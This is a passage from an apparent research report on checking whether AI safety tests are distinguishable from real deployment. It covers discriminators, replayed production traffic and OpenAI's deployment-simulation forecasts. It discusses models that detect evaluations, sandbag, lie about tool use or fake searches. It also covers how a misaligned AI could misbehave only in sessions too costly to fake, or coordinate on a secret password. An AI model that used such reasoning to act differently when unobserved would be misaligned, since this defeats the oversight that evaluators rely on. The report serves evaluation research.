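Direct questions may also be a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Nayan and colleagues tested how well 37 open-weight models recognised evaluations among 500 of Needham and colleagues' chat transcripts, and the best AUROC was 0.714. They separately measured how much the models' compliance with harmful requests changed when the prompt called the situation real, hypothetical or graded. Models that were better at recognising evaluations tended to be less affected by these framings, with a rank correlation of −0.79. An evaluator who relied on low recognition scores would therefore have been reassured about the models whose behaviour tended to change most. The two measurements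 used different prompts, so the result doesn't directly refute the upper bound, but it does show that a model can be poor at recognising evaluations when asked and still change its behaviour in response to how the prompt describes the situation.

The judges in EvalDetectBench also only read a record of what happened, so an agent that can run commands could find out more than their scores suggest.

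### Why a closeness check should train its discriminator

Li and colleagues chose prompting over fine-tuning to avoid overestimating evaluation awareness. This makes sense for their purpose, because a fine-tuned model might learn to spot evaluations by a sign that the original model would never have noticed. Its score would then be a poor measure of the original model's awareness.

For an evaluator checking whether two distributions are close, underestimating the difference is riskier than overestimating it. If the discriminator finds a difference that doesn't affect the agent, the evaluator may waste effort repairing the simulator or measuring behaviour directly. If it misses a difference that does affect the agent, the evaluator may trust a test result that doesn't carry over to deployment. Fine-tuning also can't raise the measured advantage above TV, apart from sampling error.

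One GDPval transcript shows how training a discriminator could help. The task was to build a spreadsheet, and the prompt included a statement that the final message would be graded. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as a decisive sign of an evaluation. GPT-5.4 considered the same statement but labelled the task practical, reasoning that people review real work too. With a few labelled examples, a discriminator would learn how much weight to give such a statement in these data.

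Evidence from other classification tasks supports this. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) compared prompted models with the classifiers from 24 published papers. A prompt alone was good enough to replace the original classifier on about a quarter of the test sets. With 500 labelled examples, calibration and a search for better questions closed most of the remaining gap, and fine-tuning a language model on the same examples closed almost all of it.

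Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, likewise found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover abilities that a model had been trained to hide. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the task is beyond human experts. Testing a link between two distributions avoids part of this problem, because the evaluator knows which distribution each transcript came from and so has correct labels even when no person could tell the two apart.

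A trained discriminator will use any difference that helps separate the two datasets, so the evaluator has to remove irrelevant differences first. The same agent should produce the replies in both datasets, or the discriminator should be given only the system prompt, user messages and tool outputs. The evaluator can also hold out whole sources, for instance by testing the discriminator on users and benchmarks that were not in its training data. If accuracy drops sharply on the new sources, much of the earlier accuracy came from recognising particular users or benchmarks.

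## Replayed production conversations as small steps

Models can usually recognize an invented audit because nearly everything in it is made up. An evaluator who has records of real use can start from those instead and change one part at a time. The resulting distributions are much closer to deployment, and the evaluator knows which part of each isn't real.

### Real tasks in a simulated environment

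Task realism means that an audit's tasks resemble the ones users bring. Environment realism means that, once the agent has its task, the tools and the user respond as they would in deployment. If P is the audit and Q is deployment, the hybrid argument gives

TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(tasks in P, tasks in Q) + average over real tasks of TV(environment in P, environment in Q, given the task).

The intermediate distribution in this argument has real tasks and a simulated environment. Evaluators can sample from it by taking the task from a real session and having the auditor simulate the rest.

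Souly and colleagues used this method to re-create real sessions, with a language model summarising each one as a task. Their judges found the re-creations hard to tell from real sessions. The researchers also put single transcripts into a model's context and asked whether the interaction so far had been an evaluation. Models' answers were yes about as often for the re-creations as for the real sessions. On this evidence, the sabotage audits stood out mainly because of their tasks.

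Newer judges find more flaws in the environment. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor re-create what followed. They cut every transcript off before the second user message, and the model under test compared each re-creation with the original session for the same task, in both orders. Critique refinement raised the re-creations' win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points, and the real agent harness, DISH, raised it by 6 to 16 points on three of the four models. But even with the better of the two methods, re-creations won less than 20% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and for Opus 4.8, and combining the methods didn't reliably help.

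A win rate of 20% implies a TV of at least 0.37. When both transcripts share a task, the same conversion gives a lower bound on the average TV over tasks. With only 50 tasks, the true win rate could plausibly be 30%, which would reduce the bound to 0.23. Some of the distance may come from the agent's replies, because all four models were compared against the same real sessions.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also compared every re-creation with all 50 real sessions, whatever the task. The better single method then won 33% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and 29% for Opus 4.8, so TV is at least 0.19 and 0.24, respectively. The judges did worse on the same transcripts. Real tasks vary in how much they look like tests, and a judge comparing two different tasks can mistake an odd request for a sign of simulation. Pairing transcripts by task is therefore a better way to find flaws in a simulated environment.

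### Regenerating the last reply

OpenAI's method keeps much more of the real conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information. Keep each conversation up to that message, which they call the prefix.
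2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Measure how often each known kind occurs, using another model as the grader. These rates are the forecast for the candidate.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

They track 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The misalignment categories are refined versions of those in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (Williams, Raymond and Carroll, 2025), an earlier OpenAI post on production evaluations, which are built from real traffic.

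This procedure forms a short chain. Write r(X→Y) for the misbehaviour rate when model X replies to prefixes from model Y's deployment, and r(X) for its rate in production. Then

r(X) / r(X→Y) = [r(X→X) / r(X→Y)] × [r(X) / r(X→X)].

The first factor is the effect of changing the prefixes. People may use a new model differently, and the old prefixes contain the old model's replies. The second factor is the effect of the simulated environment, which includes the tools and the software that samples the replies. Taking logarithms turns the product into a telescoping sum, like the one in this report's first section. The two effects can partly cancel. If new prefixes would raise a rate by 50% and the real environment would halve it, the forecast is too high by only a third.

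### How often models called the replays tests

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read whole conversations, including the final reply, and classify each as an evaluation or as production traffic. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for conventional evaluations, which included coding benchmarks, mathematics problems and tests for scheming. The difference implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.93 between the conventional evaluations and real use. GPT-5.2 seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

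OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations and says that models don't seem able to distinguish simulated from real traffic. The test supports a narrower claim, because GPT-5.2 wrote the final reply in both sets and the prefixes in both came from its own deployment, so only the environment could differ. The question was also poorly suited to finding such a difference. A replayed recipe request looks like production traffic even if the reply contains a subtle artefact of the simulation. A discriminator trained on replies labelled "replayed" and "original" would test for such artefacts directly.

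In 2.7 of every 100,000 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment, the newer GPT-5.4 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. In production, it did so in 2.2 of every 100,000 replies. Both rates are very low, but they count only explicit mentions.

Even if the best possible discriminator had an advantage of only 0.003, the gap between 5.4% and 5.1%, this would not give a useful guarantee here. A total variation distance of 0.003 allows any misbehaviour rate to change by up to 300 per 100,000. In GPT-5.4's deployment, 19 of the 20 tracked behaviours occurred less often than that, so each could more than double or disappear without violating the bound.

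Using accuracy to show that a discriminator's advantage is below 10 per 100,000 would take about 860 million held-out items, assuming that its true advantage is zero and that it answers each way about half the time. Counting the misbehaviour directly takes far fewer samples, because a check that rarely fires has much less sampling noise. Among 700,000 replies, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about 70 times, enough to estimate the rate to within about 12% (one standard error).

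### Forecasts checked after release

GPT-5.4 was the main test of the method. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the production results. The table shows some of the revised forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
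|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool use or results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it believes false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have done a search. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21 and got the direction of the change wrong. The median error across forecasts for several GPT-5 models was much smaller, at a factor of 1.5.

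The simulation was best at predicting large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, which had previously caused misbehaviour. Both methods covered 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 was a harder baseline to beat. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

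Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own deployment to find out where the errors came from. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was that their sampling software differed from the production system's, and they have since corrected this.

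Evaluators can measure the environment's effect before a release by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model. They can't measure the effect of new prefixes until users have the new model, but earlier releases give some idea of its size. Replaying the latest traffic may reduce this effect. Rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though system prompt changes may explain some of that variation.

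The chain also ends slightly short of full deployment, because the production data excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Forecasts that are accurate for the included traffic could still be wrong for the excluded traffic.

Outside evaluators, who have no access to this traffic, can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, the replays still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, which is significantly better than chance.

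### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replaying a chat requires little more than the text, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model make those calls on live systems could cause the harm that the evaluation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. When a command needed only the code, GPT-5.4 could run it in an isolated copy and return the real output.

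The simulation was tested on sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A prompted GPT-5.4 was given the shared prefix and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. When the simulation lacked the extra resources, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated continuation in 11.6% of comparisons, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.52. When the simulation had all of them, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated continuation in 49.5% of comparisons, which gives a lower bound on TV close to zero.

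This result is probably stronger evidence about the judge than about the distance. GPT-5.4 produced the real continuations and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, so the two sets came from different models as well as different tools. A judge that performs at chance on these pairs has probably missed the difference between models, which trained classifiers often detect easily, and could have missed flaws in the tools too. Williams and colleagues had agents improve the judge's prompt, but the same process also improved the simulator against that judge over eight rounds.

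Direct counts of misaligned behaviour give stronger support. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with simulated tools, the rates were close to those in the real sessions, roughly within the error bars. The same model produced both sets of sessions, so this comparison tests the simulated tools more cleanly.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. For the GPT-5.5 system card, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations before release. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation flaw that multiplied both models' rates by the same factor would not change this ratio, but it would distort a forecast of either rate.

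### Appending a test request to a real session

Replaying ordinary traffic rarely produces the situations that worry evaluators most. OpenAI says the method is practical only for behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would probably not include a disaster that happens once in ten million.

In *LURE: Live-usage replay evaluations for reducing evaluation awareness* (2026), Ivanov and Africa create such situations by replaying a real agent session and adding a test prompt at the end. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe the results as almost as realistic as genuine user conversations.

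The session before the added prompt is real, so the remaining difference from ordinary use is the prompt itself. Suppose an agent has spent an hour fixing a date parser, and the next message asks it to turn off the company's security logging. If users make requests of that kind in one session in 10,000, the total variation distance between the test and ordinary use is at least 0.9999. The long real history doesn't reduce this distance, but it may make the test harder for a judge to spot, because almost all the text the judge reads is genuine. A win rate near 50% would then be particularly weak evidence that the two distributions are close.

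A more useful comparison is with real sessions in which users did make that kind of request. The evaluator can run two discriminators for this comparison. The first is given only the last message and detects unnatural wording. The second is also given the rest of the session, so it can detect requests that don't fit what came before. If only the second succeeds, the evaluator should choose more suitable sessions for each test prompt.

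If both fail and the evaluator accepts the link, the test result still needs to be weighted by how common the risky requests are. If one real session in 10,000 contains a request like the added ones, an agent that complies with 20% of them would do so in about 2 of every 100,000 sessions. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest oversampling the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. Both calculations require an estimate of how common the risky requests are, which may be hard to get for uses that don't exist yet.

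### The links and their measurements

An evaluator can arrange these evaluations in a chain from an invented audit to deployment. The first step is to make either the task real, which gives a re-creation, or the history real, which gives a session with an added test prompt. Both lead to a replay of a real conversation with the user's own last message. The final steps add the new model's own users and the real environment.

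| Link | What becomes real | Discriminator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented audit to re-creation | The task | None on this pair | No distance |
| Re-creation to real session | The environment | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, prompted with pairs | TV at least 0.37 |
| Session with test prompt to session with the user's own message | The last request | None named by Ahlqvist and colleagues | Described as close to real use |
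| Old prefixes to new prefixes, in chat | The new model's users | None; graders counted misbehaviour | Rates changed by up to about 2.5 times |
| Replay to production, in chat | The tools and sampling software | GPT-5.2, prompted with single conversations | 5.1% against 5.4% called evaluations |
| Replay to production, for coding agents | The tools | GPT-5.4, prompted with pairs | Win rate of 49.5% |

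The table combines different models and different users, so adding its rows does not give a bound for one agent. No published study appears to have trained a discriminator on every link of such a chain.

A developer that counts misbehaviour directly in the replays only has to bound the changes in users and environment, not the large links near the invented audit. The environment link is the easiest one to start training discriminators on, because the developer can replay the current model's conversations with that same model and collect hundreds of thousands of labelled replies before releasing its successor.

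## How strong a discriminator to use, with a worked example

A discriminator's failure to tell two distributions apart is reassuring only if there is some reason to think the model under test would have failed too. Using a discriminator at least as strong as that model is not enough to ensure this, because the discriminators in the previous sections failed for several reasons, and size was only one of them. An evaluator has to plan for each reason separately.

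### What limited each discriminator

| Limit | Where it appeared | Budget item |
|---|---|---|
| Size and design | Particle showers: a convolutional network did better than fully connected networks with more weights | At least two discriminators of different designs |
| Training data | Two Gaussians: 50.8% accuracy where 59.9% was possible | A learning curve over growing training sets |
| Labels | Realism judges, which saw no labelled examples | Hundreds of labelled inputs, and far more for rare cues |
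| Prompting | Evaluation awareness: choosing questions for each judge raised AUROC by up to 0.08 | A search over prompts, scored on separate data |
| Willingness | Nobody has tested whether judges answer honestly | Fine-tuning, and planted differences |
| Access to the environment | Invented Git identifiers, which only an agent with a shell could check | The same tools as the agent, in a safe copy of the environment |

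Access should come first, because spending more on the other items can't make up for it.

The learning curve takes little work to produce and is often informative. In the Gaussian example, training sets of 500, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 inputs per side give expected accuracies of 50.8%, 52.4%, 56.2% and 59.2%. The accuracy at 500 is close to chance, but an evaluator who also tried 5,000 would probably notice the rise. If the curve is still rising, the discriminator needs more data. A flat curve is weaker evidence that it has enough, because a complicated difference may not show up until the training set is much larger.

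Evaluators can test the whole procedure by planting a difference. Suppose they change the wording of one error message in 5% of the inputs on one side of a link. The best possible discriminator then has an advantage of at least 0.05. If the trained discriminator has an advantage of only 0.01 on held-out inputs, it has missed most of the planted difference. Passing this test is less informative than failing it, because evaluators can only plant differences they have thought of.

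### A copy of the model as the discriminator

The simplest way to follow the rule is to fine-tune a copy of the model under test to predict which of the two successive distributions an input came from. Ahlqvist and colleagues also use the model under test to judge its own audits, but they only prompt it.

The copy starts with all of the deployed model's knowledge and also gets labels, whereas the deployed model is usually never told which of its sessions were tests. Shared blind spots also matter less than they do for other discriminators. If an input detail doesn't affect the model's internal activations, it can't affect the model's behaviour, so it doesn't matter if the copy misses it.

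Even so, the copy may be a weaker discriminator than the model in use. An agent might find a suspicious file after 80 steps of work that a copy would not see if it had to answer immediately. Letting the copy work on the task before it answers would bring it closer to the discriminator that matters, which is the model followed by the misbehaviour check.

The number of labels the copy needs depends on how the two sides differ. When Greenblatt and Roger fine-tuned models to recover abilities locked behind a password, one good demonstration was often enough for tasks with long answers, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. In *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk about this work, Roger (2025) explains that a classification label carries very little information. A label for which side of a link an input came from carries at most one bit, so a few hundred labels is the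 more realistic estimate. That estimate assumes the cue is common. If a cue appears in 1% of the inputs on one side, 400 labelled inputs from that side contain about four examples of it.

### If the copy underperforms on purpose

A model that behaves well only during tests would have a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, as a discriminator, because its failure would make the tests look realistic.

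In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain evaluations, and a blue team tried to find out which. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

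Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than identifying the sandbaggers. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both. The blue team still did badly at identifying sandbaggers, partly because the same training sometimes improved the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity doesn't matter for a distance check, because the evaluator only wants the highest accuracy the copy can reach, whether the training stopped the copy from sandbagging or taught it something new.

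The demonstrations had to come from the task itself. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not work. An evaluator checking a link can easily get such demonstrations from the task, because every input comes with a correct label.

Roger gives a reason to expect training to work even on an uncooperative model. A model has a lot of control over what it writes, but the training algorithm doesn't rely on the model's reasoning to adjust its weights. The model can still defeat the training if it can tell training inputs from test inputs, because it can then answer well on the first and badly on the second. A random split of the same pool prevents this. Holding out whole sources shows whether a discriminator has merely memorised particular users or benchmarks, but it may also let the model tell the two sets apart. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging should therefore report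 both kinds of split.

These results are encouraging but come from artificial cases. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags because of its own goals. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set one component of a model's activations close to the value it has when the model answers honestly. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning. But the component differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, so a method that works on one kind of sandbagging may fail on another. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely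 adopted approach, so it is the natural default, but the experiments don't show that it always works.

Training could also fall short when the model isn't deliberately underperforming. Recognising a simulation might take several steps of reasoning, such as comparing dates across three files, and labels alone don't show those steps. The evaluator could let the copy reason before answering and use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Greenblatt and Roger found that reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance when the model's initial answers were good enough to build on. With two labels, guessing is right half the time, so there are always correct answers to reward, but many of them are lucky guesses.

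### Reading the model's activations

A linear probe scores an input by taking a weighted sum of the model's activations, without asking the model anything. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama 3.3 70B from six sets of contrasting examples. For each set, they averaged the activations separately for the two kinds of example and used the difference between the averages as the probe's direction. They did this at each of the model's 80 layers and kept the best layer for each set.

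The best probe separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.829, which implies a TV of at least 0.41. This AUROC is slightly optimistic, because the probe's layer was chosen using the same test data. The probe preferred for its performance on other datasets had an AUROC of 0.816. Scoring the same prompts by length gave 0.584, so the probe was detecting more than length. The probe classified 94% of the prompts in one sandbagging dataset and all of the prompts in an insider trading dataset as evaluation prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.7 for probes on six more open-weight models.

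A probe can show that the model has information about a difference, but not that the information affects its behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues also prompted the model to sandbag, then tried to undo this by shifting its activations along the probe directions. This recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested deployment recovered 83%.

Low probe scores are not reassuring either. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. They used the sign to check how well other methods detect hidden awareness. They tried ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into words, and a second model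 trained to answer questions about activations. Over four datasets, the best median AUROCs were 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, respectively. On one dataset, even the best version of each method did not do clearly better than chance.

The test was harder than checking a link would be. Donnelly and colleagues built their detectors from the original Qwen model and didn't let them learn from the sign, whereas an evaluator checking a link knows where every input came from and can train a probe on the model under test. The sign is also an imperfect measure of awareness, since the model rarely produced it on agent tasks even when told in the prompt that this was an evaluation.

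The rate at which a model mentions being tested is even less reliable. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

### Extrapolating from weaker discriminators

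If no discriminator as strong as the model is available, an evaluator might test several weaker ones and extrapolate the trend. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. Chaudhary and colleagues applied probes like those of Nguyen and colleagues to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The distance of the best AUROC from 0.5 seemed to grow as a power of model size, and they proposed using the curve to forecast that distance for larger models.

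They left out the Qwen family, which did not fit the curve, and suggested that those models had seen benchmark data in training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 on the same data and found no sign of simple memorisation. Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.711 for the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell steadily with size, from 0.756 to 0.586. The highest AUROC, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which was right only 50.8% of the time when asked directly.

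With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so some of the small rises and falls are noise. The decline in Gemma 2 is too large to be noise. A power law can't continue forever, because an AUROC can't be more than 0.5 from chance.

A curve of accuracy against size for weaker discriminators can justify more concern but not less. If accuracy rises with size, a stronger model will probably do better still. If accuracy is flat at 50%, the next discriminator may still have an ability the others lacked, such as running commands. In principle, enlarging a class of discriminators can never reduce the class distance, but nothing limits how much the distance may increase. The evaluator needs an upper limit on one particular model's accuracy, and a curve of the average trend doesn't provide one.

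### Situations that cost too much to fake

An agent may also use evidence that a reader of transcripts doesn't have. The essay *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* considers a capable, misaligned AI that knows roughly how developers test it. Such an AI can estimate what its situation would cost to fake, without needing to look for flaws in a simulation, and misbehave only when that cost is implausibly high for an evaluator.

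For example, anyone can type a message offering the AI control of a nuclear arsenal, so the AI should assume that such a message is a test. But an AI with free access to a company's internal documents, experiments and staff can check details at random, and a single inconsistency would be enough to expose a fake. The essay argues that powerful AI will predictably get this kind of access because companies will want to use it for important work, which requires a lot of real information.

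Let B be the set of situations that look too expensive to fake, and suppose they make up one in 100,000 deployment sessions. No affordable test belongs to B. An AI that misbehaves only in B has a misbehaviour rate of at most 0.00001 in deployment. Even a discriminator that detects B perfectly can therefore have a tiny advantage on every link while the tests include none of the most dangerous sessions.

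A copy that only reads transcripts also can't check anything the agent didn't look at. Giving it tools and a snapshot of the environment would help, but a snapshot can't show how a colleague would have answered an unexpected question.

Some countermeasures shrink the distance itself. Withholding internet access only during tests makes them easier to tell from deployment, because access becomes a sign of deployment. Withholding it in both settings removes that sign, and applying the same filter to both sides can never increase TV. However, the essay argues that the most important tasks need the information. Its preferred remedy is for organisations to test AI on their real work, with their own data. Replayed production conversations are an example, and they show that a developer can create some convincing tests quite cheaply.

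The essay's central claim is a conjecture without a formal proof. The argument applies only to a misaligned, strategic AI, and current models mostly reveal themselves through less subtle differences. But the essay identifies a weakness of discriminators that a higher accuracy target wouldn't fix.

### Five links with 10,000 items each

Suppose an evaluator has collected all the items in the budget and trained a discriminator on each link of a five-link chain. Each discriminator is tested on 10,000 held-out items, half from each side of its link, and classifies 50.5% of them correctly. The evaluator accepts a 1% risk of error per link, so by the union bound all five limits hold with at least 95% confidence.

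The standard error of each accuracy is √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005. The upper limit on accuracy is therefore

0.505 + 2.326 × 0.005 ≈ 0.5166,

which is an advantage of about 0.033. Adding the five links gives 0.166, or about 0.17.

It is unlikely that all five true advantages are near their limits. If every link has its own held-out items, the evaluator can instead compute one limit for the sum. The five estimated advantages add up to 0.05, with a standard error of 0.022, so the 95% upper limit is about 0.087. Adding the five separate limits would give about twice that, from the same data. The calculation for the sum assumes that no discriminator has a negative true advantage that would hide a positive one elsewhere.

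Neither figure bounds the change in the agent's behaviour. Both describe five particular trained discriminators, not the best in their class. In the Gaussian example, the gap between the trained discriminators and the best in their class was about 0.18 on a single link, which is more than the 0.17 allowed for the whole chain.

To apply the 0.17 to the agent, the evaluator has to assume that on every link the trained discriminator's advantage is at least as large as the change in the agent's misbehaviour rate. This is weaker than assuming that the discriminator is the best in its class, and evaluators can partly test it by running the agent on both sides of the links where that is safe and comparing the change in its misbehaviour rate with the discriminator's advantage. If the misbehaviour rate changes by 0.08 on a link where the discriminator's advantage is 0.02, the assumption is false there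 and doubtful elsewhere. If the assumption holds on three links, that is some reason to accept it on a fourth, provided the fourth isn't a different kind of link.

Even with the assumption, 0.17 is a weak guarantee, because an agent that misbehaves in 1% of tests could misbehave in up to 18% of deployment sessions.

### Ten links and a total change of 0.001

Now suppose there are ten links and the evaluator permits a total change of 0.001. Each link may then have an advantage of at most 0.0001, so the upper limit on its accuracy must be no higher than 0.50005. Even if the observed accuracy is exactly one half, the number of held-out items n has to satisfy

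1.645 × 0.5/√n ≤ 0.00005,

which takes about 270 million items per link at a 5% risk of error. At a 1% risk, it takes about 541 million. A sample will rarely land exactly on one half. Even if the discriminator's true advantage is zero, an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level takes about 618 million, or about 860 million if the lower limit must also lie within the margin.

If we compute one limit for the sum, as in the five-link chain, the 270 million falls to 27 million per link, which is still far more than anyone has used. Li and colleagues had 746 transcripts for their whole benchmark. *DIAL* (2025) trained discriminators to tell simulated conversations from real ones and tested each on 400 sessions. A discriminator with exactly 50% accuracy on 400 sessions would give an upper limit of 0.08 on the advantage for one link.

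The permitted change of 0.001 isn't especially strict, either. For a product with a million sessions a day, it allows up to 1,000 more harmful sessions daily. That might be acceptable for rude answers but not for leaked credentials.

### Rare cues

Accuracy is a particularly poor measure when the agent responds to something rare. Suppose one in 10,000 deployment sessions contains a cue that never appears in tests, and the agent misbehaves whenever it sees the cue. A discriminator that recognised the cue perfectly and guessed on everything else would be right only 50.0025% of the time, yet with a million deployment sessions a day, the agent would misbehave in 100 of them.

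Training the discriminator is just as difficult. A training set of 10,000 deployment sessions contains one example of the cue on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Roger gives an extreme example in which AI systems plan to act together when they see a secret password. Developers would recognise the password if they tried it, but they would probably never think of it, and no sample of today's deployment would contain it.

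AUROC can also be a poor guide to how a discriminator performs on its most confident answers, where a rare cue would show up. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares ways of detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. On one set of attacks, a purpose-built detector had an AUROC of 0.83 and a prompted language model had 0.90. When each was set to flag 1% of the harmless texts, the detector caught 2% of the attacks and the language model caught 57%. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.82, caught only 0.5%, less than the 1% expected from flagging texts at random.

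Measuring a discriminator's advantage takes far fewer inputs when it flags inputs rarely than when it flags half of them, as with rare misbehaviour. If it flags about one input in 10,000 on each side, roughly 54,000 inputs per side are enough to put an upper limit of 0.0001 on its advantage at the 5% level, though the calculation is only approximate with about five flags per side. An evaluator looking for rare cues should therefore raise the discriminator's threshold and count flags on each side instead of reporting accuracy. This makes the measurement feasible, but the discriminator still has to learn which cue to flag.

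### Cheaper ways to limit the change

Using fewer links sharply reduces the number of items needed. For a fixed total margin, doubling the number of links halves the margin for each link, which quadruples the items needed per link and multiplies the overall number of items by eight. The table assumes a total margin of 0.001, exactly 50% accuracy and a 5% risk of error per link.

| Links | Held-out items per link | Held-out items in total |
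|---|---|---|
| 10 | 270 million | 2.7 billion |
| 5 | 68 million | 340 million |
| 2 | 11 million | 22 million |
| 1 | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |

Merging links doesn't bring the two ends closer together. If the ends are easy to tell apart, the merged link will fail, and the evaluator will know less about which component is responsible. It makes sense to merge links whose distributions are already very close.

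A distance based on ratios suits rare harms better than TV does. Suppose, at each link, no event is more than 1.1 times as likely on the deployment side as on the test side. Over ten links, the misbehaviour rate can then rise by a factor of at most 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 would stay below 3 in 100,000. TV over the whole chain would have to be below 0.00002 to guarantee the same limit.

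As with the KL divergence, no sample can establish such a limit without further assumptions, because a cue that appears only in deployment makes the ratio infinite. A more forgiving version allows exceptions:

m(Q) ≤ c × m(P) + δ,

where P is the test side, Q is the deployment side, m is the misbehaviour rate, c is the largest permitted ratio and δ covers events that exceed it. Differential privacy, a way of limiting what published statistics reveal about individuals, uses a guarantee of this form. Here, the ratio takes care of ordinary differences, such as real tasks being somewhat longer. Rare cues end up in δ, which adds up over the links much as TV does. The ratio therefore reduces the problem of rare harms but not that of rare cues.

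Where it is safe, running the model under test on both sides of a link is usually the best option. It directly measures the change that matters and doesn't depend on a discriminator finding the right cue. If the agent completes 30,000 episodes on each side without misbehaving, its misbehavior rate on each side is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, so the change in that rate is too. Establishing the same limit took 270 million items with a discriminator that answers each way half the time.

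Direct runs catch misbehaviour only if the check recognises the harm and the episodes include the situations that cause it. They can also miss an agent that misbehaves at random, with a small probability, whenever an opportunity looks genuine. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* calculates that with N perfectly realistic tests before each real use, the odds of catching such an agent before it does harm are about N to 1, so one test before each use gives about an even chance. If the evaluator tests only a small share of uses, the agent will probably cause harm first.

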